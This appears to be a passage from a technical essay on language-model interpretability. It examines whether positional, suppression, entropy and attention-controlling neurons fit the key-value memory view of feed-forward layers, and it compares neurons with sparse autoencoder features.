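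If larger models had fewer positional neurons but probes were just as accurate, the information would have moved out of single neurons rather than disappeared. If probes also became less accurate with size, there would be much stronger evidence that larger models encode absolute position less precisely. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information, so the final step would be to replace the position-dependent part of the residual stream with that of another position, as Dong and colleagues did in TinyLlama, and measure the change in loss at each model size. Unlike shifting the input indices, this could alter the signals from both the table and the mask, at least in the layers after the replacement.

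## What positional neurons do to the key-value memory view

Voita and colleagues set out their argument against the key-value memory view in a single paragraph. They accept that the view describes some neurons. In the largest OPT model, for example, a neuron that fires on "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are both plausible next words. Strong positional neurons, they argue, work differently:

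1. They fire according to position, whatever the text, so their keys do not match textual patterns.
2. Their values "do not seem to encode meaningful distributions over vocabulary".
3. They therefore do not match patterns in the text to likely next tokens, and feed-forward layers do some work that the view leaves out.

The activation survey is good evidence for the statement about keys, but Voita and colleagues give no figures for the statement about values. They don't specify how many values they decoded, which layers these came from or which tokens ranked highest.

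### Do the values encode next tokens?

A method from Gurnee and colleagues could supply the missing figures. They multiply a neuron's value by the output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then examine the distribution of scores. A value that promotes only years gives a few tokens very high scores and thousands of others scores near zero, while a value that suppresses only years gives a few tokens very low scores. Both distributions have high kurtosis, a measure of how much of the spread comes from extreme scores, but the skew is positive for promotion and negative for suppression. If the values of positional neurons encode nothing about the vocabulary, their scores should be distributed like those of random vectors.

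The comparison would also need other neurons from the same layer. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium that Gurnee and colleagues studied, neurons with a clear effect on particular tokens become common only after about halfway through the layers. Most of GPT-2's position neurons are in the first three layers, where unreadable values are common.

In OPT, an unreadable value in an early layer might be more informative. Voita and colleagues show four neurons that detect particular tokens, from layers 1, 5 and 10 of the 64-layer model, and the values of all four decode into sensible words. So the output matrix can decode at least some early values in that model. But these are selected examples, and nobody has published the share of early values that decode this way.

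Another test would compare the value with the text itself. Let e be the row of the output matrix for the token that actually comes next, so that e·v measures how much the value v promotes that token. Then compute

gain = average of e·v when the neuron is on − average of e·v when it is off

If the neuron stores a pattern and its continuation, the gain should be clearly positive. For a neuron whose activation depends only on position, the gain is zero whatever its value is, as long as every position in that part of the context has the same mix of next tokens. The statement about values therefore partly follows from the statement about keys. A value could still favour a recognizable group of words, such as animals, but these words would be no more likely to come next when the neuron is active.

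This reasoning doesn't apply to the first few positions. Texts open in typical ways, so a neuron that fires only on the first five tokens could have a value that promotes likely openings. Such a neuron would fit the key-value memory view quite well if we counted "the start of a text" as a pattern.

### Testing the three claims

Positional neurons have keys and values like any other neuron, so they do not contradict the formal claim that a layer outputs a weighted sum of values.

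Geva and colleagues wrote that "each key correlates with textual patterns", but this is not true of every neuron. A neuron that activates at the same positions in articles, maths problems and code is a counterexample. Only strong positional neurons qualify, because the weaker ones may also respond to a textual pattern. Voita and colleagues don't say how many of either kind they found, so we don't know how many counterexamples there are among their neurons.

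The claim about values was already weak in the lower layers, where Geva and colleagues found almost no agreement between a value's top token and the next token in the text. Many positional neurons are in those layers, so evidence from their values adds little to what was already known. Positional neurons in OPT's upper layers would provide better evidence, because values there are generally easier to decode.

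### Possible defences of the view

One possible defence of the key-value memory view is that positional neurons are too rare to matter. The best-known group has ten neurons in a layer of 3,072, or 0.3%. Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of their model. A random sample of that size from the 3,072-neuron layer would include at least one of the group only about 3% of the time.

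But the neurons that fit the view best are rare too. In the largest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that detect particular tokens, about 0.2% of the model's neurons. The ten are only the strong oscillatory neurons in one layer, so they are weak evidence of how many positional neurons there are in total.

Positional neurons may also account for a larger share of the layer's activity than of its neurons. If the ten positional neurons each fire on 30% of tokens and the others each fire on 2%, then about 64 neurons are active on an average token, and 3 of them, or nearly 5%, are positional. The ablation that could show whether this activity affects the model's predictions is missing.

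A better defence is that the view was always a statistical generalization. Although the abstract refers to "each" key, Geva and colleagues write elsewhere that "almost every" key they sampled had well-defined patterns, and that memories "often" store information about the next word. They found patterns for all 160 keys in their sample. Even at face value, this result allows for up to about 1.9% of the model's keys, or roughly 1,200, to have no pattern (at 95% confidence), so it is compatible with a few hundred positional neurons.

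This defence answers the argument from positional neurons, but a statistical claim needs a reliable estimate of how often it holds. The original experiment cannot provide one because it covered only each key's top prefixes. In Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues found no clear pattern for most of the neurons they examined. If that result is typical, ordinary neurons are a bigger problem for the view than positional ones.

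A defender could also fit positional neurons into the view by counting any direction in the residual stream as a "pattern", but then no experiment could contradict the claim about keys. Every neuron with a non-zero key responds to some direction, even in an untrained network, so the claim would reduce to the formal claim.

A narrower change would be to count as a pattern any feature of the context that a person can describe, including position. This claim could still be false, since a neuron might respond to nothing describable, but it no longer implies that the value encodes a continuation. *MemoryLLM* (2026), which proposes a more interpretable feed-forward layer, describes a related difficulty. Keys respond to vectors that already mix in the context and can change with it, so researchers have to search through text by hand to find out what activates them.

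### Neurons that suppress tokens

Other neurons fit the view badly for different reasons. The token detectors in OPT have keys that fit it almost perfectly. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector only if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. But over 80% of these neurons' values point away from the tokens that activate them. For example, the "weather" neuron gives "patterns" a score of 0.11 and "weather" a score of −0.07.

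Voita and colleagues explain this by how a token's vector must change in the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so the model benefits from removing information about the current token along the way. The key-value memory view did not include this function. The conflict is mild, though, because a word rarely follows itself, so a good prediction of what comes after "weather" should give "weather" a low score anyway.

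Suppression neurons in the upper layers are harder to reconcile with the key-value memory view. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons promoting particular tokens become more common through the second half of GPT-2 Medium, but that neurons suppressing particular tokens outnumber them near the very end. A neuron that suppresses years fires far more often when the next token is a year. Its key may match a textual pattern, but its value lowers the probability of the continuation, so its gain should be negative.

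Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they balance other neurons that promote years. If so, the layer as a whole could still predict the next token well even though many of its values, taken alone, would make the prediction worse.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Entropy neurons make the model more or less confident without favouring any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium because it had the 15th largest weights in the model, but its direct effect on the token scores varied less between tokens than any other neuron's. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron with large weights and no effect would be wasteful.

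Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed how these neurons work. Before the output matrix E turns the final residual vector x into token scores, layer normalization divides the vector by its spread. Suppose a neuron with activation m adds a value v that E maps almost to zero. If we leave out the step that centres the vector, the scores become

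(x + m·v)·E / s′ ≈ x·E / s′

where s′ is the spread after the neuron has added its value. A large m·v increases the spread, so every score shrinks by the same factor. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Doubling the spread halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the model is less certain.

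This is possible in GPT-2 Small because about a dozen of the 768 directions in its residual stream have almost no effect on the scores. The values of its entropy neurons lie almost entirely in those directions. Stolfo and colleagues held each of six such neurons at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the measurement with the normalization held fixed. Fixing the normalization made the effect much smaller for the entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

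One of the six neurons has a large effect on the model's predictions for repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which it can predict with great confidence. When they kept this neuron from rising above its average level in the original passage, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70% during the copy. The neuron normally makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

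Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy neurons in a range of models suppress copying from the context, and that ablating them significantly changes the text the models generate.

Entropy neurons are a better counterexample to the claim about values than positional neurons are. They are in the last layer, where decoding a value with the output matrix should work best. Their values decode to almost nothing, but the neurons still measurably affect the predictions. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues estimated a neuron's effect with a calculation that leaves out normalization, so it would give an entropy neuron almost no effect.

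Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Its value encodes a distribution over the vocabulary, but that distribution reflects how common tokens are in general rather than which tokens follow a specific pattern.

### Neurons that switch attention heads off

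A neuron can also affect the prediction by changing what a later attention head does. A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can attend to the BOS token, whose vector is the same in every text. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output for BOS is 19.4 times smaller than its output for an average other token. If the weight on BOS rises from 50% to 95%, only 5% is left for all other tokens, and the head has little effect.

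*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks require a default like this. In the task it studies, a model must respond only when a trigger token appears. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with almost no error must place nearly all its attention on BOS at every position without a trigger token. With ReLU attention instead of softmax, the weights don't have to sum to one, and a model can solve the task without attending to BOS in this way.

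To find neurons that control this switch, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how strongly each neuron's value pushes a later head's query towards the attention key of BOS:

h = (v·W)·k

Here v is the neuron's value, scaled to length one, W is the matrix that turns residual vectors into the head's queries, and k is the head's attention key for BOS. A positive h suggests that the neuron reduces the head's output, and a negative h that it increases it. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting a high-scoring layer 4 neuron's contribution to the input of one head in the next layer made that head attend less to BOS and increased its output, as expected from the neuron's score.

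The keys of these neurons may well match textual patterns, but their values influence where an attention head attends rather than predicting words. The values of positional neurons could work the same way. Replacing the BOS key in this formula with a head's average attention key at each position would show whether a positional neuron's value steers the head towards certain parts of the context. This needs only the weights and the average keys, so it would be a quick first step before an ablation.

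### Do feed-forward layers store knowledge?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection. They accept that neurons store patterns people can interpret, but deny that these patterns amount to knowledge.

They applied the method Dai and colleagues had used to locate facts in BERT to the grammatical agreement between words like "these" and the noun that follows. The method found one neuron for plural words and another for singular words. The plural neuron appeared in every test pair with "these" or "those" and in none with "this" or "that". So grammar is about as easy to locate in single neurons as facts are.

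Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Editing the neurons also rarely changed the model's choice. On the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%.

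They also tested the method of Meng and colleagues, which edits a whole layer. When they changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of facts, the edits changed the targeted answer more than 96% of the time but carried over to reversed statements and synonyms much less often.

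This is good evidence that the edits change associations between particular words. It is weaker evidence about what the original model stores, because a model could hold a fact in several places and an edit might reach only one of them. Positional neurons have little bearing on this dispute, because Niu and colleagues question what to call the patterns, and Voita and colleagues found neurons without a textual pattern.

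### Keys and values in gated models

Even the formal claim is harder to apply to newer models, because a gated neuron has two sets of input weights and it is not obvious which one is the key. In their formulas, Ye and colleagues use the set whose product with the input goes through the nonlinear function, while *MemoryLLM* uses the other set.

Gerstner and Schütze avoid the choice by comparing both sets of input weights with the value. If the value points in a similar direction to what the neuron detects, the neuron strengthens something already in the residual stream, which they call enrichment. If the value points the opposite way, the neuron weakens what is already there, which they call depletion. They counted two directions as similar if the absolute value of their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5.

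In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of all neurons write to a direction they also detect, rising to about 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, in which one set of input weights resembles the value and the other imposes a separate condition. All 12 models show a similar shift from enrichment in the early-middle layers towards depletion in the last few. Neurons that suppress what they detect are mostly in the early layers of OPT and GPT-2, so results from those models may not apply to gated models.

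Values in the lower layers may also enrich the residual vector by adding related information for later layers to use, such as "Dublin" when the vector represents "Ireland", without predicting the next token. A positional neuron could do the same with position. If its key and value both lie mainly in the directions that carry position, it strengthens or reshapes the positional signal already in the vector. One could check this for the ten neurons in OPT by comparing their weights with the average residual vector at each position.

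### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Ye and colleagues tested how interpretable neurons are compared with the latents of sparse autoencoders and the features of transcoders. They used SAEBench, a set of automatic tests, on five models. They also had one of the authors judge 50 randomly chosen features of each kind from Gemma-2-2B, based on the ten texts that activated each feature most, without knowing where it came from. These are the results for layer 13 of that model:

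| Measure | All neurons | Ten most active neurons per token | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Randomly initialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic explanation (higher is better) | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Detecting a known concept (higher is better) | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Splitting one concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
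| Separating correlated concepts (higher is better) | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Features with no clear pattern, out of 50 | 36 | 32 | 35 | 23 | – |

For the automatic explanation score, a language model summarizes the texts that activate a feature, then uses the summary to predict when the feature will activate on new text. Neurons score almost as well as the autoencoder's latents when only the ten most active neurons per token are counted. However, a randomly initialized model scores not much lower, so these scores do not separate meaningful features from meaningless ones very well. In the human test, most neurons and most autoencoder latents had no clear pattern. It is therefore fair to call neurons "nearly as interpretable" as the latents, but this is partly because the latents were hard to interpret too.

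The study supports using neurons as units of analysis, as do the results of Arora and colleagues on subject-verb agreement. It does not test whether a value predicts what follows the patterns that activate its key. Ye and colleagues use "key-value memories" mainly as a name for the layer's structure, and positional neurons do not contradict that structure.

Some of the 36 neurons with no clear pattern may track position. The annotator saw only the texts, so ten passages with nothing in common except the index of one token would have seemed unrelated.

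### How labelling methods go wrong

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. With a positional neuron, this can produce a label that looks convincing but explains very little. For example, the simple oscillatory neuron from the derivation has no bias, and its input is a wave of height A plus a small contribution from the current token. If a comma contributes 0.2A, more than any other token, the strongest activations will all be on commas near the peaks of the wave. A researcher who sees only the top 25 texts will reasonably label the neuron a comma neuron.

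This neuron fires on commas at 56% of positions, on tokens that contribute nothing at 50%, and on tokens that contribute −0.2A at 44%. Position therefore nearly always determines whether the neuron is on, and knowing that the token is a comma helps little in predicting it.

Decoding the value with the output matrix can be just as misleading. Every vector produces some ranking of the vocabulary, and annotators in the study by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues found themes even in random vectors. An annotator could easily label a positional neuron "sports words" because a few of its top-ranked words happen to relate to sports.

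A plot of activation frequency against position shows the problem. The comma neuron's curve would swing between 0 and 1, while a real comma detector's curve would be low and roughly flat. Plotting this for every neuron in the smallest OPT model takes about 75 million counters, one per neuron per position, which fit in roughly 300 megabytes of memory. The texts have to fill the whole context, as they did in the OPT survey.

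The same check is useful for sparse autoencoders. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* examines position-tracking latents in an autoencoder trained on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer. Labels based only on the texts that most activate these latents could be wrong in the same way as labels for neurons.
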